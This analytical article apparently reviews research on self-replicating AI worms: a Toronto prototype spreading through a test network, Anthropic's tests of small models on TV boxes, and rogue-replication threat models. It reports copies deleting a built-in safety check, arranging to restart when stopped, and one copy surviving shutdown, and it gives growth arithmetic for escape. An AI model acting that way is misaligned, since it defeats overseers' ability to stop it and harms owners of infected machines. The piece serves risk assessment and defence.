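On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies on 20.4 of them, or 61.8 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies in a run averaged 5.1 generations and never exceeded seven.

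The paper also claims that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats this. But 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 percent. The 73.8 percent figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities found. This small error doesn't affect the other results.

Single attacks were much less reliable than these totals suggest. The paper's counts for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, about one in three. The paper gives a rate of 44 percent, which apparently covers only attempts where the agent had identified the right weakness. The agents succeeded on every attempt against one machine and only once in about 50 attempts against each of two others. One Windows server had the flaw that WannaCry exploited. WannaCry carried a finished attack for it, but the AI agents had to work out the details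 each time and took control of that server only eight times in the 15 runs.

But an ordinary worm could not have matched the variety. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness looked up the published information about them, and the agents took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

### The model stayed outside the network

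In these main runs, the worm never copied its model. The researchers wanted to run all 15 experiments at once but had only 30 GPUs, so they put the GPUs in a shared pool outside the test networks, with an inference server on each. The five GPU hosts had no GPUs attached. When the worm captured one, it launched extra copies of itself there, as it would have done after gaining a GPU, but the model still ran on the shared pool.

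The Hacker News (2026) mentions the shared GPU pool. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reports that the worm carries a copy of its model. The worm was designed to do this, but it did not do so in the experiment that produced the figure of 20.4 machines.

The researchers tested the missing step separately, on the same five hosts with real GPUs attached. They gave the agent the administrator's login details, so it only had to do the installation. The agent got a full copy, with its own model server, running in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent), and a light copy in 30 of 32 (93.8 percent). With so few attempts, the true rate for full copies could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent. Guan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to engineering work such as installing the right software, configuring the server and checking that other copies could connect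 to it. When this failed, the agent could still leave a light copy behind.

In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B used a general-purpose harness and produced a working copy in 16 of 28 runs after it gained access. The Toronto agent did somewhat better with a purpose-built harness, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Installing a model was a weak point in both experiments.

| | Copy with its own model | Light copy |
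|---|---|---|
| Bytes per copy | tens of gigabytes | harness and its software libraries |
| What a host needs | GPU with about 80 GB of memory | an operating system that can run the harness, and a route to a model |
| Worked, once the agent had access | 22 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Possible hosts in the test network | 5 | 33 |
| What stops it | removing the copy | removing the copy, or cutting it off from every model |

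No single run had the worm break into a GPU machine, install its model and then spread using that model. The main runs also couldn't test whether the worm survives losing a GPU machine, because every request went through the first infected machine to the same pool. The paper's claim that the worm forms a self-sustaining process is a reasonable inference from two separate experiments, but neither demonstrated it.

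### How many copies one GPU can serve

The memory left over for working context limits how many requests a GPU can handle at once. The pool's ten A100s could each handle about three, and its 20 newer cards, with 96 GB each, about six. That makes about 150 in all, or ten for each of the 15 runs.

A copy that is always waiting for the model takes up one of these places permanently, so a GPU can serve only three to six such copies. Copies also spend time running commands and waiting for other machines to reply. If the model's share of the time is w, then

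copies per GPU = parallel requests ÷ w

If w is one half, a GPU serves six to twelve copies. By the end of the week, the 15 runs together had about 306 copies on 30 GPUs, or about ten per GPU, but many of the copies would have had nothing to do because the harness reserves each target for one copy. In a network of 33 machines, no more than about 17 copies could attack at the same time.

The pool's 30 GPUs provided 5,040 GPU-hours over seven days, or about 16.5 for each of the 306 copies. This is an upper limit on the computing time each infection used, because the GPUs may have been idle for part of the week. At that rate, one GPU produces about 1.45 new copies a day, however many light copies it serves.

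With a fixed number of GPUs, the worm grows by roughly the same number of machines each day instead of doubling at regular intervals. Guan and colleagues observed growth that was linear at first and then slowed. The fixed pool may be one reason, but not the only one, since a single copy at the start of a run couldn't have kept ten places busy. The worm probably infected the easiest machines first, which would have made up for the small number of attackers.

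Exponential growth requires the worm to capture GPUs as it spreads. If G is the number of GPUs it controls, k the number of new copies per GPU per day, and q the share of newly infected machines that provide a working GPU, then

dG/dt = k × q × G

and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ (k × q). In the test network, 5 of 33 machines were GPU hosts and installation worked 68.8 percent of the time, so q was about 0.10. With k at 1.45, the number of GPUs would double every 4.6 days. If one newly infected machine in a hundred provided a GPU, it would double every 48 days, and at one in a thousand it would take 477 days.

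These doubling times depend on a prototype that nobody had tuned for speed. If each infection took a tenth of the GPU time, every doubling time would be a tenth as long. A worm that looked for GPU machines would also raise q. But adding cameras and laptops shortens the doubling time only if they lead to GPU machines that the worm couldn't otherwise have reached.

### Why half the network took five days

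The worm took about five days to reach half the machines. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of model calls that each target requires. For each action, the harness makes five separate calls to the model to make a plan, check the plan against earlier failures, choose a command, summarise the result and judge whether the attack is making progress. An attack of 40 actions therefore takes about 200 calls.

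The 996 attempts come to about 66 per run. That is one every two and a half hours for the whole group of copies, while a single Slammer host tried thousands of addresses a second. The longest chains averaged up to 33 hours per generation, compared with 54 minutes per hop in Palisade's international chain. However, Palisade's agents had the name of each target in advance and attacked servers that had one simple flaw.

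Much of the delay came from working out each attack, as an accident showed. In a run that the researchers excluded from their results, they had mistakenly packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The copies found and shared the passwords, and took over most of the network much faster because they could log in instead of working out attacks. After 80 hours the researchers tried to shut down every copy but missed one, which spread through the network again.

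Five days is long compared with the outbreaks of classic worms. Slammer infected nearly all its victims before anyone could block it, and WannaCry's outbreak ended in less than eight hours. A security team that noticed the Toronto worm on its first day could isolate the infected machines and fix the weaknesses before it reached most of the others.

But that team has to notice it. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to Mandiant, which is twice as long as the worm needed. The prototype would probably have been easier to spot than most intruders, because it made connections on unusual ports, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same passwords across the network. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, but they warn that an attacker could use the same model to plan ways of avoiding detection. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company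 Irregular, thinks clumsiness will give such worms away. "They do weird stuff, and that can trigger security defences," he told the New York Times in a story The Star carried.

The five days the worm took to reach half the network will also get shorter. If model calls took up nearly all of that time, hardware ten times faster would cut it to about 12 hours. The researchers note that an attacker who started with a single GPU might be slower than their prototype, which had the equivalent of two throughout.

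### How much the harness made up for a small model

Earlier evaluations had treated models that fit on one GPU as too weak to spread by themselves. Guan and colleagues write that such models typically have less technical knowledge, write faulty code, repeat attacks that have already failed and lose track of passwords they found earlier. The researchers argue that the models have good enough judgment and mainly lack information, which a harness can provide.

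The worm's harness divides an attack into eight phases, each with its own goal and tools, and checks that the agent has reached one goal before it starts the next. It stores discoveries outside the model's context and brings back only those relevant to the current step. A library supplies advice that fits the situation, ready-made tools handle fiddly routine jobs, and the harness makes the agent change its approach after repeated failures.

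The copying stage shows most clearly that this helped. The agent kept making errors when it tried to install itself using its own commands. After the researchers wrote special tools for the job, it started a working copy on 88 percent of the machines it controlled. The recently published flaws also support the argument. On two of those three machines, the agents needed only a single document with public instructions to succeed in 28 of 40 attempts, so here the reference material did replace knowledge that the model lacked.

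The paper concludes that the harness's design limits such agents more than the model's ability does. Its experiments can't establish this, because the published results don't include runs of the same model without the harness or of a larger model with it. The failures also suggest that the model mattered. Of the attacks that failed after the agent had found the right weakness, 66 percent failed because of faulty attack code or commands, which the researchers attribute to the model's small size.

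The other studies they cite don't settle the question either. In their summary, a system called Incalmo succeeded in 37 of 40 test networks after its developers redesigned the framework around the model, but it used large hosted models. Wei and colleagues improved a 32-billion-parameter model's performance by more than 40 percent using eight GPU-hours, though their methods included self-training, which may have changed the model itself.

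Retrying made up for much of the unreliability. When one copy failed against a machine, another could try later with a fresh line of reasoning. Each new copy took about 3.3 attempts on average, so a worm left undisturbed for a week could keep growing even though about two in three attacks failed. The harness and the lack of opposition both let each copy make more attempts.

### Who pays for the computing

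Guan and colleagues argue that the marginal cost of the worm, meaning the cost of one more infection, is zero for the attacker because the worm runs on stolen computers, and that this disrupts the economics of security. In Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet*, Papernot more cautiously said he expected the cost to drop to "nearly zero".

The claim of near-zero marginal cost is true of the attacker's bills if the worm can sustain itself on captured GPUs, which the main runs didn't test. Ordinary worms also have near-zero marginal cost, according to the paper's introduction, and Slammer's author paid nothing for the 75,000th copy. The new worm differs by making tailored attacks cheaper. These used to take hours of an expert's time for each target.

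An attacker could make tailored attacks cheaply even with rented GPUs. An A100 rents for one or two dollars an hour, so 16.5 GPU-hours would cost about $16 to $33 for each infected machine. The newer cards in the pool cost more to rent, so the real figure would be somewhat higher, but still far below an expert's fee. The stronger reason to steal GPUs is that a worm that rents them leaves a payment trail and stops when the provider closes the account.

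A stolen GPU also has limited capacity. Each new light copy leaves less of it for the others, so an infection slows the rest of the worm even when it costs the attacker no money. The victim pays for the electricity and loses the use of the chip, and may notice both. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, but most of those are already in use.

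### A network with no defences

The researchers chose conditions that favoured the worm, to test the agent's reasoning rather than its ability to find rare targets or avoid detection. They intended every machine to be vulnerable, but a set-up error made one of the GPU hosts impossible to break into in ten of the 15 runs. Real networks have a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones, and an agent can't always tell them apart before it attacks.

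That would multiply the computing needed. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and attacks on the rest took just as long, each new copy would need about 33 attempts and up to 165 GPU-hours, or about a week on one GPU. A company with that mix of machines would also see about 14 times as many failed attacks for each success.

The test network had no antivirus software, no active firewall and nobody watching for intruders. Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer at the security company TrustNet, told TechTarget that "real enterprise networks are messy", with inconsistent set-ups and security tools that would make spreading harder than in a laboratory. That inconsistency could also help an agent that adapts to each machine, since the Toronto worm exploited neglected systems and forgotten passwords. Antivirus software and monitoring are stronger reasons to doubt that the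 worm would spread as easily on a real network, and the experiment tested neither.

The network was also flat, so every machine could connect to every other. Most large companies divide their networks so that, for example, a camera can't connect to a payroll server. Guan and colleagues expect even basic divisions to limit the worm's reach substantially.

The simulated camera and printer also made the test easier. They were virtual machines running Linux on the researchers' servers, so they used the servers' processors. Mirai's operators had to compile their program for several processor families to infect real devices, and that program was only about 100 KB. The Toronto harness needs extra software libraries and much more memory, and the test can't show whether it would run on a cheap camera.

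The worm was harder to switch off than an ordinary one in at least one respect. The researchers had written a safety check to stop copies from starting outside their laboratory. The check misfired on two kinds of machine, and several times the parent copy read the error message, found the check in the new copy's code and deleted it. In two runs, copies arranged, without being asked, to restart automatically if someone stopped them. WannaCry's outbreak ended because every copy followed a check in its code, and an agent that can rewrite its own program can't be relied on to do that. The researchers contained the worm with controls on the host servers, outside the machines it could reach.

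The GPU machines are a better target for defenders than the light copies. In the test network, all 33 machines could have run light copies, but at most five could have run the model. If defenders disconnected those five, and any GPU machines outside the network that the worm was using, the light copies could not choose another command. But they would still be installed, and could resume the attack as soon as one of them reached a working model.

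## Anthropic's tests on cheap consumer devices

In the Toronto design, every infected laptop or camera depended on a few GPU machines that defenders could disconnect. Zhou and Freeman, from an Anthropic team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, looked at whether cheap devices could run the model themselves. They wrote in a 12 October 2026 report that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. Such a replicator would have no central point to switch off, though the number of copies might take days to double.

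The claim is a forecast based on three separate tests, each covering a different part of the process. No small model copied itself from one household device to another in any of the tests.

### A worm made mostly of weights

A weight-based replicator is malware that carries a model's weights and the software to run them. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the report, lists five steps by which it spreads. The agent finds a target on the network, gains the ability to run programs on it, transfers the payload, starts the model there, and repeats the process from the new device.

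The last step turns a successful intrusion into a worm, and it requires the new copy to be about as capable as the original. This is hard on cheap devices because the models small enough to fit on them still make mistakes when they combine the steps.

### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

An agent could examine an unfamiliar device and work out which software to install, whereas Mirai's operators compiled a version for each processor family. Zhou and Freeman tested this ability with Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, which got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware.

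Tom's Hardware names several of the machines, including Nvidia's small Jetson Nano boards, Apple computers, Intel Xeon servers, a gaming PC and data-centre chips from Google and AMD. Adapting to such different machines is new for a worm. But most of these machines are far more powerful than a TV box, and getting inference running is only the fourth of the five steps.

Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 45 percent of attempts when it started from nothing. When each generation left notes for the next, the rate rose to between 61 and 84 percent, according to Centrum.cz. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives 84 percent as the rate by the fifth generation. A model that succeeds 45 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of at least one success in five independent tries, so a low rate per attempt is compatible with success on eight types out of nine.

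The next copy read the notes before it started, so it could avoid mistakes that earlier copies had made. The model's weights stayed the same. A few pages of notes add only kilobytes to a payload of several gigabytes, although they take up some of the working context.

The improvement compounds with each round of copying. If every copy makes one attempt per round and nobody removes any, one copy becomes about 41 after ten rounds at a 45 percent success rate, or about 445 at 84 percent.

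In Palisade's tests, success fell from one round of copying to the next. Notes might have helped there too. They would probably help most when a worm moves between devices of the same kind, but wrong notes would pass to later copies as easily as correct ones.

### One model across fifteen TV boxes

For the second test, Zhou and Freeman used real consumer hardware, 15 unbranded Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model was Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 13 GB. Each box had 4 GB of memory according to Tom's Hardware, or 1 to 4 GB according to Centrum.cz, so no single box could hold the model.

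The natural way to share the model is to give each box a block of consecutive layers, as with any poorly connected machines. In a model with 30 layers, for example, each of 15 boxes would hold two. The first box processes a token through its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on. The last box picks the next token and sends it back to the first.

The extra boxes add memory without adding speed, at least for one stream of text, because they work in turn. The time for each token is roughly

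time per token = active bytes ÷ memory speed + number of boxes × delay per transfer

Running Gemma at 4 bits requires reading about 2 GB of memory per token. At 5 GB a second, a plausible speed for a cheap box, this takes 0.4 seconds, however many boxes share the work. The 15 boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, or about 2.6 seconds per token. Much of the difference probably comes from their weak processors, which have to do the arithmetic as well as read the data.

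At that speed, a step in which the agent writes 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes, so the group of boxes could complete about 34 such steps a day. Writing the 50,000 tokens assumed earlier for breaking in and setting up a copy would take 36 hours, compared with a few minutes on a data-centre accelerator.

A small model may need even more than 50,000 tokens. Anthropic used the token counts from its set-up experiments and the speed of the boxes to estimate that Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours to get inference running on a new host, and Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours. If Gemma spent all of that time writing, it would produce roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens for set-up alone.

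Using a mixture-of-experts model made text generation much faster. An ordinary 27-billion-parameter model would have to read almost seven times as much memory for each token. On the same boxes it would probably generate about 0.06 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token step would take nearly five hours.

On hardware this slow, copying the files is quick compared with the rest of the set-up. Sending 13 GB over a home connection that uploads at 20 Mbit/s takes about an hour and a half, which is one or two percent of Gemma's estimated set-up time. Halving the payload would hardly speed up the replicator unless the smaller model also ran faster or made fewer mistakes.

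### Spreading the boxes over many homes

The 15 boxes shared a local network, whereas those in a real botnet would mostly sit in different homes. Tom's Hardware points out that the local network's short delays considerably increased the measured speed. If each transfer took an extra 50 milliseconds, the 15 transfers per token would add three-quarters of a second and lower the speed to about 0.30 tokens a second.

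Tom's Hardware is probably right that so much traffic would be easy to detect across a whole botnet, but each home would see little of it. One device's share would be a fifteenth of Gemma's weights, or less than 1 GB, which is smaller than many films. Models of this size typically pass about 3,000 numbers per token from one layer to the next, or 6 KB at 16 bits each. At 0.39 tokens a second, a box generating text in a chain of 15 would send only about 19 kilobits a second. The camera in the NANOG test used about four times as much to scan for new Mirai victims. Feeding the model a long prompt would move far more data, and a TV box that exchanges data with 14 unfamiliar devices all day is unusual at any volume.

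A model spread over many homes is also fragile. If each box has a one percent chance per day of dropping out because its owner unplugs, restarts or replaces it, a group of 15 has a 64 percent chance of staying complete for three days. It has a 40 percent chance of staying complete for six days, about how long Gemma would need to set up one new copy. The replicator could keep spare boxes with duplicate layers, but each spare is another device to break into.

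A sensible agent that needed 15 break-ins for every new copy would work out one and write an ordinary script for the other 14. Working out each one from the beginning, at 36 hours per device, would take an impractical 22 days. Tom's Hardware suggests a similar hybrid, with conventional code for routine work and a model for unexpected problems. Such a worm would be mostly conventional malware and would need much less computing power.

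### Eight emulated devices and an open port

Only the third test involved spreading across a network. Anthropic set up eight machines in Google's cloud, each running an Android 15 emulator (software that imitates an Android device), behind a firewall that contained the experiment. The researchers started an agent on the network, and it had to reach the other machines, transfer files and set up an inference server on each.

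With GLM-5.2 directing the work, the agent reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence. The smaller models could ask a larger model for help, but according to Tom's Hardware they couldn't make meaningful use of this option.

From its separate server, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on each machine instead of copying itself. Llama was a stand-in, like the Qwen weights that Claude and GPT agents installed in Palisade's tests. The setup most resembles the Toronto worm's light copies, because the model making the decisions ran elsewhere. Switching off the GLM-5.2 server would have stopped the spread, whereas the forecast replicator would have no such central point of failure.

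The researchers also left the emulated devices open to connections without a login through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets developers control a device from another computer. The agents used this tool to get in. Reuters also reports, in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, that the simplified tests removed some security steps. The Dispute Index, a site that tracks public controversies, reports in *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) that Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on what would happen in the real world.

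An open debugging port is more realistic on cheap TV boxes than on a phone. On standard Android, the owner has to turn the debugging tool on and, since version 4.2.2, approve each new computer that connects. But Centrum.cz reports that researchers at Synthient, who documented the Kimwolf botnet early in 2026, found that some unbranded boxes left the factory with the port open. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak without an AI model choosing its steps. An agent's ability to find its own way in adds almost nothing against devices this badly protected.

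| Test | Model | Result | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up inference | Qwen3.5-9B | worked on 8 of 9 types of hardware | finding a device and breaking into it |
| Running one model on many devices | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 0.39 tokens a second on 15 real TV boxes | all copying |
| Copying across a network | GLM-5.2 on a separate server | reached all 8 emulated devices in 4 of 5 trials | security at the entry point, and the model's own weights |

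Anthropic ran only one test on actual TV boxes, and it did not involve copying. The only copying test was run without actual TV boxes. The report lists smart ovens, refrigerators and robot vacuum cleaners as possible future hosts for part of a model.

### A botnet the size of Kimwolf

Anthropic estimated the computing power of a hypothetical fleet of such devices about as large as Kimwolf. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Based on the speed it had measured, the company estimated that their combined output would roughly equal that of 40 Nvidia H100s, which are previous-generation data-centre accelerators, or five ordinary eight-GPU servers.

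At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies produce about 52,000 tokens a second, so to equate them with 40 H100s, Anthropic must have assumed about 1,300 tokens a second per chip. An H100 serving many requests at once could probably produce more than that from a model with only 4 billion active parameters. The copies would then match fewer than 40 chips, which fits Centrum.cz's description of the figure as a maximum. With the same assumed H100 speed, using the slower speed for boxes in separate homes would lower the figure from 40 to about 31.

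The estimate might be too low. If 0.39 tokens a second was the speed of a single stream, each box was idle most of the time, and a group could in principle work on several requests at once. The boxes have little memory to spare for the extra working context, so the gain might be small. Even if the estimate is wrong by several times in either direction, the total is a tiny amount of computing power for two million stolen devices.

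Tom's Hardware calculates that setting up two million devices at 28 hours each would take one agent about 6,300 years. That is correct as total labour, but the elapsed time would be much shorter because each new copy would help set up more devices. Growing from one copy of Gemma to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. If each doubling takes as long as the estimated set-up, 71 to 150 hours, the whole process takes 7 to 15 weeks.

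This is a minimum, since it leaves out finding targets, breaking into 15 of them for each copy, and failed attempts. Digital Trends says the number of copies would double in roughly a day, but Zhou and Freeman wrote "days", and even the fastest estimate for Qwen3.5-9B is 28 hours. Qwen3.5-9B wouldn't fit on one box either, because its 4-bit weights take up 4.5 GB and Android needs some of the memory.

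### Growing faster than owners clean up

Mirai infections doubled in 76 minutes, but a replicator that needs days gives internet providers time to act. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, Zhou and Freeman cite evidence from Mirai infections that quarantining infected homes cleared 92 percent of them within 14 days, compared with 74 percent when nobody notified the customers.

If infections disappear at a steady rate, a 92 percent drop in 14 days means they halve every 3.8 days, and a 74 percent drop means they halve every 7.2 days. An outbreak grows only if, without removals, it would double faster than defenders can halve it. Under quarantine, a replicator that needed four days to double would shrink. Gemma's estimated set-up time alone, three to six days, is close to this threshold. Qwen3.5-9B, at 28 to 51 hours, would still grow if its break-ins were quick.

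The Mirai figures may not carry over to an AI replicator. Rebooting a device removed Mirai, but in two runs of the Toronto worm, copies arranged to restart themselves. A provider also needs to recognise the infection, and a box sending 19 kilobits a second attracts less attention than one taking part in a large attack. Still, the calculation shows why speed matters so much to how hard a replicator would be to shut down. Even with no central control, a slow worm can die out if owners and providers remove copies a little faster than it makes them.

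Manufacturers can also reduce the number of possible hosts. Britain has banned default passwords on connected devices, and Zhou and Freeman argue that safer factory settings would help against AI and scripted botnets alike. Those settings would do little about the millions of unbranded boxes people have already bought.

### How the forecast for small models was drawn

Anthropic used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate when small models would catch up with GLM-5.2, whose capability it took as the level needed. Based on the past improvement of models with up to 30 billion parameters, it projected that they would reach that level by about the end of 2026. Anthropic calls this a rough estimate.

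The delays that Epoch AI measured offer a partial check. Subtracting the four-month lag of open-weight models from the 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one gaming card suggests that small models trail the best open-weight models by roughly two to eight months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so a small model should match it on general benchmarks between late August 2026 and late February 2027, a range that easily includes the end of 2026. Qwen3.8-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, eight points below GLM-5.2's, also supports this estimate.

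The weaker assumption is that a model's index score predicts its performance on the task. Small models may match GLM-5.2 on the index and still fail on the emulated devices, because equal benchmark scores don't guarantee equal reliability over many steps.

The threshold is also uncertain. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the sequence, so the ability required lies between that of the best model that failed and that of GLM-5.2. If it is well below GLM-5.2's, small models could reach it sooner than forecast. On real devices that require a password, the threshold would be higher than in the test, and small models would reach it later.

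The trendline also does not measure how fast the model would run. A 30-billion-parameter model as capable as GLM-5.2 would still need a group of TV boxes and would write less than one token a second on them. It might make fewer mistakes and so need fewer tokens, which could shorten the set-up considerably. The forecast therefore supports the claim that a small model could soon complete the steps, but gives much weaker support to the claim that such a model could spread through household devices faster than people removed it.

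As of 19 October, the Dispute Index's timeline of the controversy listed only the report's publication. Ten days later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into attacks, but that model has 744 billion parameters, so the result doesn't test the forecast. The forecast could be tested fairly cheaply by giving the newest models under 30 billion parameters the same eight emulated devices and counting how many they reach without help.

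### What the critics got right

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site.

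Kurtzer's first two objections are right if he is using the words strictly, because GLM-5.2 installed another company's model and entered through a port that needed no login. His third objection is harder to accept. The researchers chose the goal and started the agent, but GLM-5.2 had to choose the commands and deal with whatever went wrong. The other open-weight models also all failed in the same conditions, which is evidence against the charge that the set-up guaranteed success. We can still learn something about ability from an easy test that only the strongest model passes, but very little about real devices.

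Some critics, including Martin, who spoke of "vendor exaggeration," also suspected Anthropic's motives. The Register accused the company in a headline of stoking fear by conjuring up a threat that didn't yet exist. Anthropic sells AI models, and Digital Trends notes that the leading AI companies were calling for slower development and more regulation at the time. A warning that small open-weight models are dangerous could also hurt competitors who release them.

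That is a good reason to check the claims, and the opening summary sounds more alarming than the experiments justify. But Anthropic itself supplied some of the strongest evidence against the threat, including the 40 H100s, the set-up times of several days and the description of its copying result as an upper bound. A report meant to exaggerate the danger would probably have left these details out. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took the report as a reminder to watch for when models cross a threshold of ability.

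Zhou and Freeman say that nobody yet has a full rogue replicator. They think the first ones might be slow and scattered. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：小型AI模型或数月内可自我复制* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, they compare such replicators to a digital slime mould living on poorly protected devices. Human attackers may not bother breaking into many kinds of cheap device, while a lightweight agent could spend days on each one. The researchers argue that the spread of slow replicators would be an early warning of faster ones able to break into better-protected machines.

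Anthropic's own results suggest the order could be reversed, with agents spreading on GPU servers before they spread on TV boxes. GLM-5.2 can already direct the copying and runs on an eight-GPU server, while no small model can yet do the same work on TV boxes. Palisade's agents had also copied working models onto GPU servers five months before the report. An attacker who can get a few good GPUs has little reason to wait until millions of TV boxes can be used.

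## Hijacked GPUs, rented servers and stolen model accounts

A replicator could rent good GPUs, take over other people's machines, or send its prompts to a model that somebody else runs and pays for, so an attacker doesn't have to find a good GPU on every victim's network.

### Agents that earn their own rent

In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a loop in which an AI system earns money, acquires resources, copies and improves itself, and uses the copies to earn more. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* calls this the self-proliferation threat model. DeepMind later tested its Gemini models on parts of this loop, with tasks such as installing a 7-billion-parameter model on a cloud machine and getting it to answer a simple question.

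METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a more detailed version in November 2024 under the name rogue replication. It starts when a model's weights leave their developer's control through theft, open release or the model's own escape. Copies of the model then make money, legally or by fraud, spend it on GPUs, and spread over many hidden clusters so that the authorities can't find them all. METR saw no decisive barrier to such a population growing large. As an example of the money involved, it suggested that agents with 5 percent of the market in business email compromise would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. (In this fraud, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment.)

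$100 million would rent 5,700 to 11,400 A100s for a year at the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give, and each could run the 27-billion-parameter model from Palisade's four-country chain. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model needs two newer H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so the same money would pay for 1,400 to 2,300 copies for a year.

For a replicator that rents servers, model size matters mainly because larger models cost more to run. A copy on one A100 has to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent. At the H100 prices above, an eight-GPU server, roughly what GLM-5.2 needs, costs $480 to $770 a day, although many agents could share it.

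Suppose the agents spend everything they have on GPU time, and each dollar spent brings in r dollars after a time T. The number of GPUs then multiplies by r in every period T, so

doubling time = T × ln 2 ÷ ln r

If the agents collect their money weekly and earn 10 percent more than they spend, the number of GPUs doubles about every seven weeks. If they earn twice what they spend, it doubles every week. If they earn 10 percent less than they spend, they lose half their GPUs in under seven weeks, however good they are at copying themselves.

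There is little evidence about what r would be for agents working alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-4 and Claude could navigate websites to get computing resources and set up basic inference servers. It also gives an estimate that replicating autonomously would require the ability to complete tasks that take people several weeks. GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR has since put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is close to the limit of what its tasks can measure and much nearer the threshold, but still short of it.

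In a scenario on the Alignment Forum, based on the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, about 100,000 rogue AI instances exist by November 2026, and 70 percent of them work to make money. A stronger model leaks in early 2027, and the population grows to about a million. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026 that nobody yet had a full rogue replicator, so events haven't followed the scenario so far. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, thought a model roughly as able as a human at many tasks would be too large for more than a few million instances to run.

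GPU rental companies can stop a replicator that rents its servers by closing its accounts, and banks can freeze its money. Cryptocurrency weakens the banks' control. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually the same as acquiring resources, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. This is why some replication tests check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. But the agent still needs a rental company that accepts the coins and doesn't shut down the server after complaints.

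Some of the concern about escaped agents has since shifted to agents that stay inside AI companies. Air and colleagues note that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing. Such agents could use the company's own GPUs instead of renting servers.

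### Counting the GPUs

The Toronto worm was designed to run on captured GPUs, so its reach depends on how many exist. Nvidia doesn't publish unit sales, so Guan and colleagues estimated the number from its data-centre revenue over four years, which they put at $472 billion, and prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. They arrived at 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs, most with enough memory for the worm's model.

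Dividing one by the other gives 12 to 19 million, slightly below their range. The revenue total also looks about $100 billion too high. Guan and colleagues list $15.0 billion for fiscal 2023 and $193.7 billion for fiscal 2026. Nvidia reported about $47.5 billion and $115.2 billion for the two years between, so the four years total $371 billion. Some of that came from networking equipment and other products that aren't GPUs, so the last row of the table subtracts 15 percent, which is a guess.

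| Revenue used | GPUs at $40,000 each | GPUs at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $472 billion | 11.8 million | 18.9 million |
| $371 billion | 9.3 million | 14.9 million |
| $371 billion less 15 percent | 7.9 million | 12.6 million |

In the same appendix, Guan and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.76 million data-centre GPUs shipped in 2023 alone. Nvidia's revenue for the closest fiscal year works out at about $12,600 per chip, half the lowest price in the main calculation, so many of them were presumably cheaper chips with less memory. The total could therefore be higher than the table shows, with a smaller share able to hold an 80 GB model. Ten million suitable chips is a reasonable working figure.

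Very few of the ten million would be suitable hosts. Nvidia has told investors that large cloud companies account for roughly half of its data-centre sales. These companies have security teams and keep track of which GPUs are in use. The chips also come in groups, usually eight to a server and sometimes many thousands to a cluster, so an attempted break-in could yield many GPUs or none.

A rough count multiplies the stock by three fractions:

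suitable GPUs = stock × share reachable × share vulnerable × share with free memory

Suppose an intruder could reach a tenth of the ten million GPUs, 1% of those were exploitable, and a fifth of the exploitable ones had enough free memory. That leaves 2,000 GPUs, or 250 eight-GPU servers. These fractions are invented, and if all three were too high or all too low by a factor of three, the answer could be as low as about 75 GPUs or as high as 54,000. The total number of GPUs is known much better than any of the fractions, so counting shipments more carefully would hardly improve the estimate.

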